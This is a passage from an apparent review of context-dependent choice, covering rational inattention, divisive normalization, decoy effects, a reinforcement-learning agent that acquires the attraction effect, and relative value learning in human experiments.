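Matějka and McKay's chooser pays a price c for each unit of information and can learn anything it likes, with any pattern of errors. It maximizes the expected value of what it picks minus the cost of what it learns. It never pays to distinguish between two signals that lead to the same choice, so the information it buys equals the mutual information between the options' values and its choice. Raising the probability of choosing option i in a given state then brings in v_i and costs an extra c log(P_i / P0_i). At the optimum, the difference between the two is the same for every option that the chooser ever picks, which gives

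P_i = P0_i exp(v_i / c) / Σ_j P0_j exp(v_j / c)

Here v_i is option i's actual value, P_i is the probability of choosing it given the actual values, and P0_i is the average probability of choosing it over all the values the chooser thought possible. The formula measures information using natural logarithms, so one bit costs 0.69c. The chooser always picks the best option if c is zero, and goes by its prior beliefs if c is very large.

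Suppose the options look alike beforehand, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the chooser's beliefs. Then P0_i is the same for all of them and cancels, leaving the softmax formula, which economists call the logit rule. The odds of choosing A over B are exp((v_A − v_B) / c). If A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and c = 1, the odds are e, or about 2.72 to 1. Adding a third option that also looks like the others beforehand does not change these odds, whatever it turns out to be worth.

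This chooser satisfies IIA because doing so is the best policy given the cost of information. This result also counts against the weaker version of the inevitability claim, that limits on information make context-dependent choice optimal. But it depends on measuring the cost by mutual information and on the options looking alike, and neither condition always holds.

### When prior beliefs bring in the menu

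IIA fails in the formula when a new option changes the ratio of P0_A to P0_B. The simplest case is when the new option duplicates an existing one. Someone who knows that a red bus and a blue bus take equally long gains nothing from telling them apart, and Matějka and McKay prove that such a person treats them as one option. Adding a second bus then draws riders only from the first, a sensible prediction that the standard model does not make.

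They also consider buses that are similar but not identical. Each bus is equally likely to be fast, worth 1, or slow, worth 0, and a train is worth 0.5 for certain. Suppose information costs 0.4 per unit. With one bus and the train, the chooser takes each half the time. If a second bus always has the same speed as the first, the chooser still takes the train half the time. If the speeds are independent, the chooser takes the train only about 15% of the time, because at least one bus is probably fast and it is worth finding out which. When the correlation between the speeds is below about −0.3, the chooser never takes the train, even though both buses are sometimes slow.

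Regularity can fail too. Matějka and McKay's example has two states of the world and three options. The following payoffs are one version of it:

| | State 1 (75% likely) | State 2 (25% likely) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | −1 |

Suppose information costs 0.5 per unit. With only A and B on the menu, learning the state for certain would cost 0.28 and raise the average payoff by only 0.125. Partial information would also cost more than it adds to the payoff, so the chooser learns nothing and always picks B. Adding C makes knowing the state more valuable. The chooser now acquires a fairly accurate signal and picks C about 95% of the time in state 1. The same signal leads it to pick A about 95% of the time in state 2. The average probability of choosing A rises from zero to 27.5%, which no random utility model allows.

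In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) turned this example into an experiment. People saw 100 balls, of which either 49 or 51 were red, and could look for as long as they liked. A safe option paid 50 points, each worth a 1% chance of $20. In one version, a second option paid 40 points if 49 balls were red and 55 if 51 were, so people had little reason to count. The researchers then added a third option that paid 100 points if 49 balls were red and nothing otherwise, which made counting worthwhile. Regularity clearly failed, in broadly the way the theory predicts. The failure also rules out models in which people receive the same noisy information on every menu and make the best use of it, because such models satisfy regularity.

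But rational inattention does not explain the attraction effect. If the chooser knows beforehand that the target beats the decoy in every state, it never picks the decoy, so P0 for the decoy is zero and the decoy drops out of the formula. The target and competitor keep the probabilities they had without the decoy. The decoy can matter only if it changes what the chooser believes about the other two options, or if the chooser has to spend effort to discover that the decoy is useless. A chooser with noisy estimates can also gain by comparing options, but this is a different reason for using the whole menu.

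### A fixed price or a fixed capacity

Neurons seem to limit the total amount of information they process more than they penalize each unit of it, and Sims's 2003 version of the theory has a fixed capacity. The chooser can process information up to that capacity without penalty, and cannot process more. The formula still holds, but c is now the value of a little extra capacity, and that value depends on the menu.

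Suppose each option is equally likely to be worth 1 or 2, independently of the others. On a menu of two, the chooser has just enough capacity, 0.08 bits, to choose an option worth 2 over one worth 1 with odds of 2.72 to 1. On a menu of three, the same capacity has to cover more possibilities, so c rises from 1 to about 1.19 and the odds fall to 2.32 to 1. A fixed capacity therefore produces context-dependent choice, but in its mildest form, because the better option is still chosen more often, as with a shared divisor.

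This differs from divisive normalization in one testable way. The chooser decides what to learn before it knows the values, so c depends on what it expects from the menu. With a menu of three, the odds of A over B are the same whether C turns out to be worth 1 or 2. In normalization with late noise, those odds depend on C's actual value. A fixed capacity alone would therefore not produce a distractor effect like the one Louie and colleagues reported, but it could reduce accuracy on larger menus.

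Experiments can separate a price from a capacity by changing the reward for a correct answer. With a fixed capacity, a larger reward should not improve accuracy, since people already use all the capacity they have. Dean and Neligh ran such a test with the same display of balls, and Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, give the pooled results. The two theoretical rows here use the first column to set the capacity or the price:

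| Chance of the prize for a correct answer | 5% | 40% | 70% | 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 67% | 71% | 72% | 75% |
| Predicted with a fixed capacity | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Predicted with a fixed price | 67% | 99.7% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

People did better when more was at stake, but the improvement was far smaller than a constant cost per unit of information implies. Averaging over people with different costs could produce this weak response, but Dean and Neligh also found it in individuals. In the 2023 version of their paper, they conclude that the data fit best if costs respond more flexibly to incentives than mutual information allows and if some states are harder to tell apart than others. For example, it is easier to tell 60 red balls from 50 than to tell 51 from 50, but the standard cost formula ignores such differences.

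Caplin and colleagues derived a general test of whether the set of things a chooser can learn is fixed. A fixed set fails the test if the information people gathered for one reward would have earned them more at another reward than the information they gathered there. It failed when people judged the proportion of colored balls, recognized shapes or counted. It did not clearly fail when they judged the size of an angle, perhaps because more effort doesn't help much with angles. Caplin and colleagues also mention an earlier study that applied the test to a machine-learning system for spotting pneumonia in chest X-rays. The system's predictions were inconsistent with a fixed set but consistent with costly learning.

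A neuron's maximum firing rate doesn't rise with the reward, but people can look longer and average out the noise. They therefore have some control over the capacity that matters for a choice. A fixed capacity seems most plausible when time is short or looking longer wouldn't help.

### A price that varies by assumption

Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2019), in *Choice-theoretic foundations of the divisive normalization model*, connect normalization to a related idea about costs. Their chooser already knows the values but pays to make its choices less random. *Rational Imprecision*, their 2016 draft, gives the details. On menu M, the chooser maximizes

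Σ_i P_i v_i − F(M) (H_max − H)

where H is the entropy of its choices, H_max is the entropy of choosing completely at random, and F(M) is the price of reducing randomness on that menu. The solution is softmax with F(M) in place of c:

P_i = exp(v_i / F(M)) / Σ_j exp(v_j / F(M))

Dividing every value by F(M), adding independent Gumbel noise to each and choosing the option with the highest total gives the same probabilities, so any choices that fit one of these two descriptions also fit the other. Divisive normalization is the special case where F(M) is a constant plus the sum of the values on the menu.

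They also satisfy two conditions on behavior. First, whichever of two options is more popular on one menu must be more popular on every menu that contains both. Second, when the menu changes, the log odds of choosing one option over another must be multiplied by the same factor for every pair of options the menus share. If a larger menu makes choices between tea and coffee more random, it must do the same for tea and cocoa.

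The model allows large violations of regularity. In one of Steverson and colleagues' examples, the options are worth 3, 2 and 1. The worst option is chosen 12% of the time when the best is the only alternative and F is 1, but 30% of the time when all three are available and F is 10. The first condition still rules out reversals like the one with cars.

The theorem shows that softmax is the best response to a given price F, but it assumes that F depends on the menu, so it doesn't prove that normalization is optimal. If F is the same for every menu, the choices satisfy IIA. Steverson and colleagues motivate the cost partly by Landauer's principle in physics, which sets a minimum energy for reducing entropy. That minimum depends on temperature, which doesn't change when the menu grows, so the physical argument alone would favor a constant F.

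### When normalization is the efficient code

The remaining question is whether efficiency can justify the particular way normalization depends on the menu. Glimcher writes that mathematical analyses suggest normalization comes close to maximal efficiency per spike. *Divisive normalization is an efficient code for multivariate Pareto-distributed environments* (Bucher and Brandenburger, 2022) proves an exact condition under which normalization is an efficient code.

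They consider a group of neurons that each encode one quantity, such as the value of one option. Their formula is slightly more general than the one from the monkey recordings because it can raise each value to a power and weight each value separately in the divisor. They call a code efficient if it maximizes the mutual information between the values and the neurons' noisy responses. When noise is very low and all firing rates require the same energy, an efficient code uses every available combination of firing rates equally often.

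Normalization does this if and only if the values follow a particular multivariate Pareto distribution and the formula's power and weights match that distribution. In the simplest case, where the lowest possible value is zero and the power is 1, the probability that every option on the menu exceeds its own threshold s_i is

P(all v_i > s_i) = 1 / (1 + Σ_i s_i / σ_i)

where σ_i sets the typical size of value i. With one option and σ equal to 50, this is the lifetime distribution from the earlier example, and the efficient code is the same fixed curve. The menu enters when there are several options, because their values are then related. One way to generate them is to draw an independent random number for each option and divide all of them by another random number that the whole menu shares. Very large values are fairly common, and menus tend to be cheap or valuable as a whole. The other options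 are then informative about the scale.

The efficient code depends on the menu partly because the options' values are correlated and partly because the neurons share a limit on their total firing. Bucher and Brandenburger compare normalization only with codes that obey the same limit, with each neuron's rate weighted as in the divisor. Suppose two neurons can together fire at most 100 times a second. If each has its own fixed curve, their maximum rates can add up to no more than 100, for instance 50 each. Fixed curves then reach at most half of the combinations of rates that the shared limit allows, which wastes at least one bit for any distribution of values. But if each neuron could fire up to 100 times a second regardless of the other, and the values were independent, the best fixed curves would already use every combination equally often, so adapting to the menu would add nothing. A bound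 on each neuron therefore justifies a menu-dependent code only if the neurons also share a limit or the options' values are related.

For other distributions, normalization falls short of the maximum, and the theorem doesn't establish by how much. The amounts of juice in the monkey experiments had a fixed upper limit, so they could not have followed a Pareto distribution. If high firing rates use more energy, the matching distribution changes, and Bucher and Brandenburger give the general formula. Testing the theory therefore requires an assumption about how energy use depends on firing rate.

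Their own evidence comes from vision. They measured the responses of two standard image filters to 100 natural photographs, and the Pareto distribution fitted them better on average than a common alternative with the same number of parameters. They have no comparable data on the values people choose among, although they note that wealth and income often follow Pareto distributions.

Even in a Pareto world, normalization is not the only efficient code. With two options, one neuron could carry A's normalized value while the other carried the unused part of the firing budget, which is 100 minus the sum of the two normalized values. This code is just as efficient because it uses every combination of firing rates equally often, but choosing the option whose neuron fires more would make no sense. So a code's efficiency doesn't determine how the brain should use it to choose.

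The theorem also assumes very low noise, so it does not cover the late noise through which normalization makes choices less reliable. Bucher and Brandenburger prove that the formula is invertible, so without noise a readout could recover the original values exactly. In the earlier example, the responses to A and B were 37.5 and 31.25, which add up to 31.25 less than the maximum of 100. Multiplying each response by 50 / 31.25 gives back 60 and 50. With C on the menu, the responses of 30, 25 and 20 add up to 25 less than the maximum, and multiplying by 50 / 25 again gives 60 and 50 for A and B.

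Finally, conveying the most information is a different goal from choosing well. A chooser benefits most from telling options apart when confusing them would lead to a much worse choice, but a code that maximizes information gives no extra weight to avoiding such mistakes. Bucher and Brandenburger acknowledge this and leave open under what conditions normalization would be efficient for choice.

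## A reinforcement learning agent that acquires the attraction effect

Context-dependent choice could still be unavoidable in a weaker sense, if a chooser could avoid it only by making more mistakes. The best argument for this applies to choosers who are unsure what their options are worth. Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, assume that people get two kinds of noisy evidence from a menu. They roughly calculate what each option is worth, and they notice which option is higher on each attribute. Making the best use of both produces the attraction effect, so Howes and colleagues call such preference reversals "inevitable signatures of a rational response". Under rational inattention, a chooser who can acquire any information it likes gains nothing from an obviously inferior decoy, but the chooser in Howes and colleagues' model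 has to rely on the evidence it gets.

### What a decoy can reveal

Suppose A, B and D have values drawn independently from the same distribution, and the chooser knows nothing else about them. A and B are then equally likely to be the better of the two. Now the chooser learns that B is better than D. Of the six equally likely orders, three remain possible, which from best to worst are B-A-D, B-D-A and A-B-D. B beats A in two of them, so the probability that B is better than A rises to 2/3. Learning that B is better than D raises the chooser's estimate of B's value and leaves its estimate of A's value unchanged.

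Suppose the chooser also calculates which of A and B is better, and this calculation is right 60% of the time. If it favors A, the odds for A are 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 2, or 0.6 to 0.8, so B is still more likely to be better. The best policy is therefore to always choose B, which is right 67% of the time, while following the calculation is right 60% of the time. If the calculation were right 90% of the time, the odds for A would be 0.9 to 0.2, and the chooser should ignore the decoy.

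The same reasoning applies to each attribute separately. Suppose each gamble's chance of winning is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100%, and its prize any value from $0 to $40. The chooser sees only how the gambles rank on each attribute. With two gambles, the higher chance averages 67% and the lower 33%. With three, the averages are 75%, 50% and 25%. Prizes follow the same pattern. The target has a better chance of winning than the competitor but a smaller prize.

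| Third gamble | Target | Competitor | Third gamble's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67% of $13.33 = $8.89 | 33% of $26.67 = $8.89 | |
| Decoy worse than the target only | 75% of $20 = $15 | 25% of $30 = $7.50 | 50% of $10 = $5 |
| Decoy worse than both | 75% of $20 = $15 | 50% of $30 = $15 | 25% of $10 = $2.50 |
| Extreme option that makes the target the middle one | 50% of $20 = $10 | 25% of $30 = $7.50 | 75% of $10 = $7.50 |

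This chooser shows both an attraction effect and a compromise effect. A decoy that is worse than both gambles has no effect. Castillo's data suggested this condition, which the normalization formulas lack. If the attributes added up instead of multiplying, the attraction effect would remain, but the three options in the last row would tie. The ranking would then match the one produced by counting wins, which is the best policy for someone who knows only the order of the scores.

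The chooser's goal is always to get as much money as possible. The decoy changes only the chooser's beliefs about which gamble offers the most. So context-dependent choices do not show that an agent lacks a stable goal.

### How much depends on the noise

Howes and colleagues simulated a chooser that combines noisy calculations with noisy comparisons, and tested it on gambles from a 1991 experiment by Wedell. In one problem, the main gambles were an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15, both worth about $10 on average. The decoy was either a 78% chance of $10, which has worse odds and a smaller prize than the first gamble, or a 62% chance of $13, which is worse than the second in both ways. For three decoy positions, the simulated chooser favored the target, the gamble that is better than the decoy in both ways, as people had. Like people, it showed no effect for a control decoy that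 favored neither gamble.

The attraction effect grew as the agent's calculations became noisier and shrank as its comparisons became noisier. It disappeared when the calculations had no noise. It also depended on the gambles the agent expected to meet. The effect fell sharply when larger prizes almost always came with smaller chances of winning (a correlation below about −0.9), and it reversed at −1. Under these conditions every gamble is worth about the same, so being better than another gamble is not a sign that a gamble is good.

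Dean, Enke and colleagues prove a more general result in *Reference Points as Information* (2026). In their model, the chooser has normally distributed beliefs about each attribute's value, receives a noisy signal of it, and sees without error how the options rank. Whatever the signals, adding a decoy that is worse only than the target raises the chooser's estimate of the target relative to the competitor. Comparisons matter more when the chooser is less certain about values, and not at all when there is no uncertainty. This would explain why the effect in British wine sales was close to zero among frequent buyers. The paper also cites an experiment by Graeber and Enke in which making people more certain about their decisions reduced the influence of comparisons.

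Range scaling predicts that a decoy with a lower score on the target's weak attribute helps the target more. Dean and colleagues' model predicts the opposite, because beating a very bad option is little evidence that the target is good. The gambling experiment by Soltani and colleagues fits poorly with the model's prediction, since only distant decoys had a detectable effect. But people can also see more easily that a distant decoy is worse than the target, and the model's prediction can reverse if it allows for errors in the rankings.

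Phantom decoys, which people can see but not choose, are a bigger problem. Howes and colleagues' model predicts that a phantom better than the target will make people less likely to choose the target. This happened in the gambling experiment, but Pettibone and Wedell found the opposite with consumer products, for four of the five phantom positions in one experiment. In their other experiment, 79 of 262 people showed a consistent increase in target choices, 27 a consistent decrease, and the rest no clear pattern. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* raises a similar objection to explaining decoy effects by the information that decoys provide.

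The calculation that B is better with probability 2/3 also assumes that D is a random draw. In an experiment, the researcher chooses D to be worse than B, so the fact that B beats D is no evidence of B's value. Treating D as random usually does little harm there, because researchers make the target and competitor about equally valuable. It could be expensive for a buyer if a seller placed a decoy next to an overpriced product. Context-dependent choice is the best policy for a particular mix of menus, but it may be a poor policy when somebody designs the menu to exploit it.

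### Training an agent to look before it chooses

Howes and colleagues worked out the best choices by brute force, sampling at least a billion menus. Chen, Chang and Howes (2021), in *Apparently Irrational Choice as Optimal Sequential Decision Making*, asked whether an artificial agent would learn the same behavior. Their study is an early demonstration that training for reward can produce an attraction effect that nobody programmed in.

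They used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. On each trial, the agent faced three gambles whose probabilities and prizes it could not see directly. It had twelve possible actions:

- Six comparisons, each showing which of two gambles had the higher probability or the larger prize.
- Three calculations, each giving a noisy estimate of one gamble's expected value.
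- Three choices, each of which ended the trial.

The agent earned 1 point for choosing the gamble with the highest expected value and lost 1 point for choosing any other. It also lost points for each comparison or calculation, so it had to learn which information was worth the lost points and when to stop. In the version that Chen and colleagues fitted to human choices, it lost 0.01 points per comparison and 0.1 per calculation. The error in a calculation had a standard deviation of 4, which is large for gambles worth about 10 on average. One comparison in ten gave a random answer, so about 7% of comparisons were wrong. Training used 3 million samples, and the results are averages over ten runs.

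To test whether comparing options improves choices, Chen and colleagues trained an agent that could only calculate, another that could only compare, and a third that could do both. They measured the average expected value of the gambles each agent chose. Always choosing the best gamble would give 16.29, and choosing at random would give about 9.8. All three agents came close to the maximum when there was no noise. As noise increased, all three did worse, but the agent that could do both always did better than the other two.

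An agent could do so well without calculating anything because probabilities ranged from 0 to 1, while most prizes were fairly close to the average of 19.6. An agent that always picked the gamble with the highest probability would get about 0.75 × 19.6 = 14.7. Comparisons would be less useful on menus where large differences in probability were offset by large differences in prize.

The agent that could do both also showed the attraction effect. On Wedell's gambles, it chose the target more often than the competitor with the same three decoy positions as people did, and it chose the two equally often with the control decoy. A single trained policy also produced the compromise and similarity effects. Training did not reward the agent for choosing targets, and the training menus were drawn at random.

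The attraction effect weakened as calculation noise fell, as in the earlier simulations. It also weakened when comparisons became noisier or the penalty for gathering information rose. Depending on these settings, the gap between the target's share and the competitor's ranged from 0 to more than 0.43, compared with 0.17 and 0.14 in two human experiments. *Implications of Human Irrationality for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chang and Howes, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reports that the agent made fewer calculations and more comparisons when calculations became noisier, and did the opposite when comparisons became noisier.

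The order of the agent's actions suggests why a decoy mattered. The agent usually began by calculating the value of all three gambles. On random menus, it usually chose next. On attraction menus, it next compared two prizes about nine times out of ten, and one of them was most often the decoy's. The target and competitor in these menus are worth almost the same, so the calculations would not have shown which to choose, and the agent had reason to gather more information. People seem to be affected by decoys in similar circumstances. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* (Farmer, Warren and colleagues, 2016) found that the effect persisted when one of the main gambles was better than the other, but disappeared when the difference was large.

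### What the researchers supplied

Chen and colleagues added the noise to the observations before the network received them, so a network a thousand times larger would have received the same noisy numbers. The agent also had only one slot in its record for each calculation, so it apparently could not reduce the noise by repeating a calculation and averaging the results. An agent allowed to multiply 0.83 by 12 exactly, as a computer can, would have had nothing to learn from a decoy.

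Chen and colleagues also gave the agent comparison as a ready-made action, with a tenth of the penalty for a calculation, so it had to learn when to compare options but didn't have to discover that it could. The agent that could only calculate had no direct way to learn that one gamble beat another on both attributes. To reproduce the human results, the researchers retrained the agent with different noise levels and penalties until its choices resembled people's. In the version they fitted to Wedell's data, they also distorted the calculations, so that a 50% chance counted as about 35%. This distortion probably gave the agent another reason to rely on comparisons.

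These choices limit what the experiment can show about capacity, but they do not make the result trivial. Many quantities are harder to judge than the value of a gamble. An agent judging essays or business plans may well be able to compare two more easily than it can score either one accurately. If it can compare them, training for reward should push it toward using the whole menu. The agent would then make better choices on average, but someone who controlled the menu could influence those choices.

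### Discarding information to resist late noise

Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, make a related argument that involves no inference from a decoy. They assume that people consider attributes one at a time and keep a running total for each option. For each attribute, people add the higher score in full but multiply the lower score by 1 − w, where w is between 0 and 1, before adding it. They call this selective integration.

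Suppose w is 0.5 and three options have scores of (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2), which all add up to 6. The first option beats the second by 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.5 to 1 + 0.5 + 3 = 4.5. By the same arithmetic, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. These preferences are circular, so no fixed ranking of the options could produce them.

This process discards information, and without late noise (noise that enters after the scores are added up) it makes choices worse. For example, it selects (3, 4, 4) over (6, 3, 3), although the second has the higher total. But it also exaggerates most differences, which helps when there is late noise. Suppose an option with scores of (6, 5) competes with one at (5, 4), and each total is then subject to noise with a standard deviation of 5. Ordinary addition gives totals of 11 and 9, and the better option wins about 61% of the time. Selective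 integration gives 11 and 4.5, and the better option wins about 82% of the time. In simulations by Tsetsos and colleagues, the most accurate value of w was zero without late noise, rose as late noise increased, and fell back toward zero as early noise increased.

In the first experiment, 28 people watched two streams of nine bars each, shown in pairs at 0.4 seconds a pair, and tried to pick the stream whose bars were taller on average. When the averages were equal, people chose the stream that won more of the individual pairs about 62% of the time. The effect was similar when the display slowed to one pair a second, so lack of time does not seem to be the main cause. In a later experiment with repeated choices between job candidates, 11 of 21 people had significantly circular preferences, although only 3 did on a stricter test.

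People whose choices implied more late noise also had higher values of w, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.81 in the four experiments. Tsetsos and colleagues take this as evidence that people use selective integration to compensate for noise. They checked that their fitting method did not create the correlation. But both quantities come from fitting the same model to the same choices, so someone who used a different rule might appear to have both high noise and a high w.

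The argument also depends on a limit like the one in efficient coding theory. Multiplying every score by 3.25 would widen the gap between 11 and 9 as much as selective integration does, without causing circular preferences. Tsetsos and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough increase in all the inputs could outperform selective integration, but they assume that the brain lacks the resources for one. This is plausible for neurons, but an artificial network can usually multiply scores by a constant with almost no extra computation.

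*Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons* (Mezzadri and Woodford, 2026) provides more recent evidence that people compare options attribute by attribute, even when they don't need to. In the experiment, 112 people saw two sequences of seven numbers, one pair at a time, and judged which sequence had the higher average. Every condition used the same numbers, and only the pairing changed. People were most accurate when the numbers in each pair were close in value. The pairing would have made no difference if they had valued each sequence separately. Selective integration was one of several possible explanations, and the best models combined distorted comparisons with noise that depended on the size of the differences.

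### Networks of different sizes

If limited capacity causes context-dependent choice, shrinking a network should strengthen the attraction effect. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this by training an agent for reward and varying the size of its network.

The nearest recent work is *Consideration Circuits* (2026), which studies networks of linked softmax units. A single softmax cannot produce an attraction effect, because it satisfies IIA. A circuit in which two softmax units feed a third, with six trained parameters, almost exactly reproduced a set of choice shares in which a decoy raised the target's share from 50% to 60%. A very small network can therefore represent the effect. But *Consideration Circuits* fitted the network directly to the choice shares, so it does not show whether a small network would learn to choose this way when trained to earn as much as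 possible.

A direct test would give the agent exact probabilities and prizes, let it work out their value, and compare networks of different sizes. Any noise in its estimates would then come from the network's limits. The test would also check whether the attraction effect faded with further training, since even a small network may be large enough to learn to multiply two numbers.

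## Values learned in one set of options and used in another

People often learn what an option is worth while choosing between it and a few others, and later have to compare it with options from outside that set. Psychologists study this with a two-phase task. In the learning phase, people choose repeatedly within fixed groups of two or three options and see what the options pay. In the transfer phase, the experimenters regroup the options and people choose again, usually without seeing further payoffs. If people stored only how each option compared with the rest of its original group, rather than what it paid, they could prefer an option that pays less than another in the new group.

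Anlló, Bavard and colleagues (2023), in *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD*, ran this task with 561 people in 11 countries. In one kind of group, both options paid either 10 points or nothing, one of them 75% of the time and the other 25%. In another, the chances were the same but the prize was 1 point. Suppose a learner divides every reward by the largest prize in the group:

| Option | Average payoff | Average stored value |
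| --- | --- | --- |
| 75% chance of 10 points | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| 25% chance of 10 points | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 75% chance of 1 point | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 25% chance of 1 point | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the transfer phase, people chose between the 25% chance of 10 points and the 75% chance of 1 point. The first option pays more than three times as much on average, but its stored value is a third as large. People chose the first option 33% of the time overall, and less than half the time in every country. When people saw the same two options explicitly described as lotteries, they chose the better one about 60% of the time, so a dislike of risk does not explain the result.

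Relative values help during learning. People picked the better option about 80% of the time in both kinds of group, although the options' average payoffs differed by 5 points in one and half a point in the other. A softmax chooser that stored actual payoffs and was right 80% of the time with the larger difference would be right only about 53% of the time with the smaller one. *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* found that people who relied more on relative values learned better in groups with small stakes but made worse choices after the regrouping.

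A learner could avoid the trade-off by also remembering the largest prize in each group and later multiplying the learned values by it. The monkeys that chose between juices behaved as if they made this kind of correction, but people in the transfer phase mostly do not.

The options present during learning can distort later choices even when they are no longer on the menu, whereas in the attraction effect the distorting option is still there. Once learning stops, each option has one stored value, and a softmax choice between stored values satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) on every later menu. The learner's preferences are then consistent but partly wrong, and they would have been different if it had learned the same options alongside different ones.

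### The range or the total

The example divides by the largest prize, which is range coding when the smallest payoff is zero. Divisive normalization would divide by the total payoff of the group instead. The two formulas often predict the same choices, so Bavard and Palminteri designed the experiments in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* to separate them. They varied both the range of payoffs in a group and the number of options:

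| Option's average payoff | Other payoffs in its group | Range code | Divisive code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 14 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 14 and 32 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 86 | 14 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 86 | 14 and 50 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 14 and 86 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

If people used the divisive code, they would prefer the 50-point option from a group of two to the 86-point option from a group of three. Under the range code, the size of the group would not affect their preference.

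Eight experiments included 500 people. In the first three, with 150 people, each group of options appeared 45 times, and people usually saw the payoffs of all the options in the group after choosing. They then chose between every pair of the ten options. The best options from groups of three were at least as popular as the best options from groups of two, contrary to what the divisive code predicts. People also chose the 50-point option less often if they had learned about it alongside the 86-point one, which would not be expected if they had stored the actual payoffs.

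Bavard and Palminteri fitted each formula to the learning phase and used it to predict the 180 choices in the transfer phase. The average score, a log-likelihood on which values closer to zero are better, was −117 for range coding, −143 for divisive normalization and −275 for actual payoffs. Guessing would score about −125, so range coding scored best but did only slightly better than guessing. One reason is that people still chose 86-point options more often than 50-point ones, so they had kept some information about actual payoffs. Another is that they chose the middle option of a group almost as rarely as the worst. Raising the range-coded values to a power, about 3 on average, improved the score to −98. A power of 3 turns a value of 0.5 into 0.13.

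People seem to give the middle options a low value because they rarely choose them. In two later experiments, the best option in some groups was visible but unavailable on half or three quarters of the trials, so people chose the middle option far more often. They then valued it much more in the transfer phase.

People also misjudged the payoffs when asked directly. They rated each option's average payoff from 0 to 100, and their ratings depended on how the option had compared with the others in its group. Choices simulated from these ratings closely matched people's actual choices. So the distortion was already in what people believed about the options and cannot be explained by noise in the final comparison.

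### When a third option lowers both of the others

*The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative* (2025) separates learning from choice even more cleanly. Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos tested 30 people in a laboratory and 68 online. In each of 48 rounds, people learned the values of three colored coins. The best coin was worth 50 or 55 points, the second was worth 5 less, and the third was worth either 18 or 40. The coins appeared one at a time, three times each, and a cloud of moving dots showed each coin's value for 0.75 seconds. People then estimated every coin's value and chose between two or three of the coins.

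Participants gave lower estimates for both good coins when the third coin was worth 40. The effect size, measured in standard deviations of the change across people, was 0.66 for the best coin and 0.42 for the second-best. The estimated gap between the two good coins shrank only slightly (an effect size of 0.21), and only in the online experiment.

In the choice phase, the value of the third coin had no detectable average effect on how often people chose the best coin over the second-best. The pooled data were about nine times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one. Whether the third coin was available also made no difference. A more valuable third coin made some people more accurate and others less, but the effect on each person was nearly the same with and without the third coin on the screen (correlations of 0.90 and 0.92), so it must have arisen during learning.

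Neither normalization formula fits all of these results. Divisive normalization predicts the lower estimates, but not the improvement in some people's accuracy. The range formula that Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos tested predicts higher estimates when the third coin is better. Unlike Bavard and Palminteri, they did not subtract the lowest value first. With that subtraction, if the other two coins are worth 55 and 50, raising the third coin from 18 to 40 would lower the second coin's value from 0.86 to 0.67. The second coin's estimate did fall, but the formula would leave the best coin's value at 1.

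The model that fitted best assumes that people repeatedly compare pairs of coins from memory, with some errors, and value each coin by how often it wins. A third coin worth 40 wins more of these comparisons than one worth 18, which lowers the value of both good coins. The gap between the two good coins' values can grow or shrink depending on how often people compare each pair. This makes the model more flexible than its rivals, but it still fitted best after a penalty for extra parameters.

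The experiment resembles the one in which Louie and colleagues found that a more valuable third option made monkeys less accurate. Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos suggest that those monkeys may still have been learning the options' values during the choices, when they received only the reward they had picked. An animal that picks a good third option more often gets less practice with the other two, so it could become less accurate without normalizing values.

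### Is memory the limit?

*Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* found that when two options had the same history of rewards, people preferred the one they had learned about next to a poor alternative. Storing relative values could save the brain some effort, but other explanations of this preference do not involve a compressed scale. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, explain it by habit. Someone who learns about an option with a 70% chance of a reward next to one with a 20% chance soon picks the better option almost every time. When the alternative has a 50% chance, the 70% option is harder to recognize as better, so people pick it less often and form a weaker habit.

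Wagner and colleagues tested this idea on nine new tasks with about 350 people and on six older data sets of about the same total size, including Bavard and Palminteri's last two experiments. A model that combined ordinary reward learning with a habit of repeating choices outperformed every normalization model they tried. This habit would also explain why making people choose the middle options raised the value of those options. But it cannot explain the lower estimates of the coins, because people had clicked on each coin equally often before estimating its value.

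Another possibility is that people reward themselves for getting the best result available. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* reports an experiment in which people chose between options that lost a little on average but had been the best in their group, and options that gained a little but had been the worst in theirs. They chose the option that gained only 40% of the time. A model with this internal reward and a range model both described the choices adequately.

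*Training diversity promotes absolute-value-guided choice* (Solomyak, Sharp and Eldar, 2022) provides the most direct evidence on memory. Over ten days, 27 people learned how often different images paid a coin, either three images at a time or six. Learning appeared more relative with three, whereas a shortage of memory should have made it more relative with six. After learning three at a time, people were 7 percentage points less accurate on new pairs of images than on familiar pairs, but after learning six at a time, their accuracy was practically the same on both. When two images paid equally often, people chose the one that had ranked higher in its group 63% of the time after learning three at a time and 49% after learning six, though this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

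Solomyak and colleagues suggest that a larger set of options makes it more obvious that an option's value does not depend on the other options, and that the options may later appear in new combinations. On this account, relative learning looks like a flexible policy that people abandon when they expect to need absolute values. A brain with plenty of memory could follow the same policy.

### Language models with the full record in view

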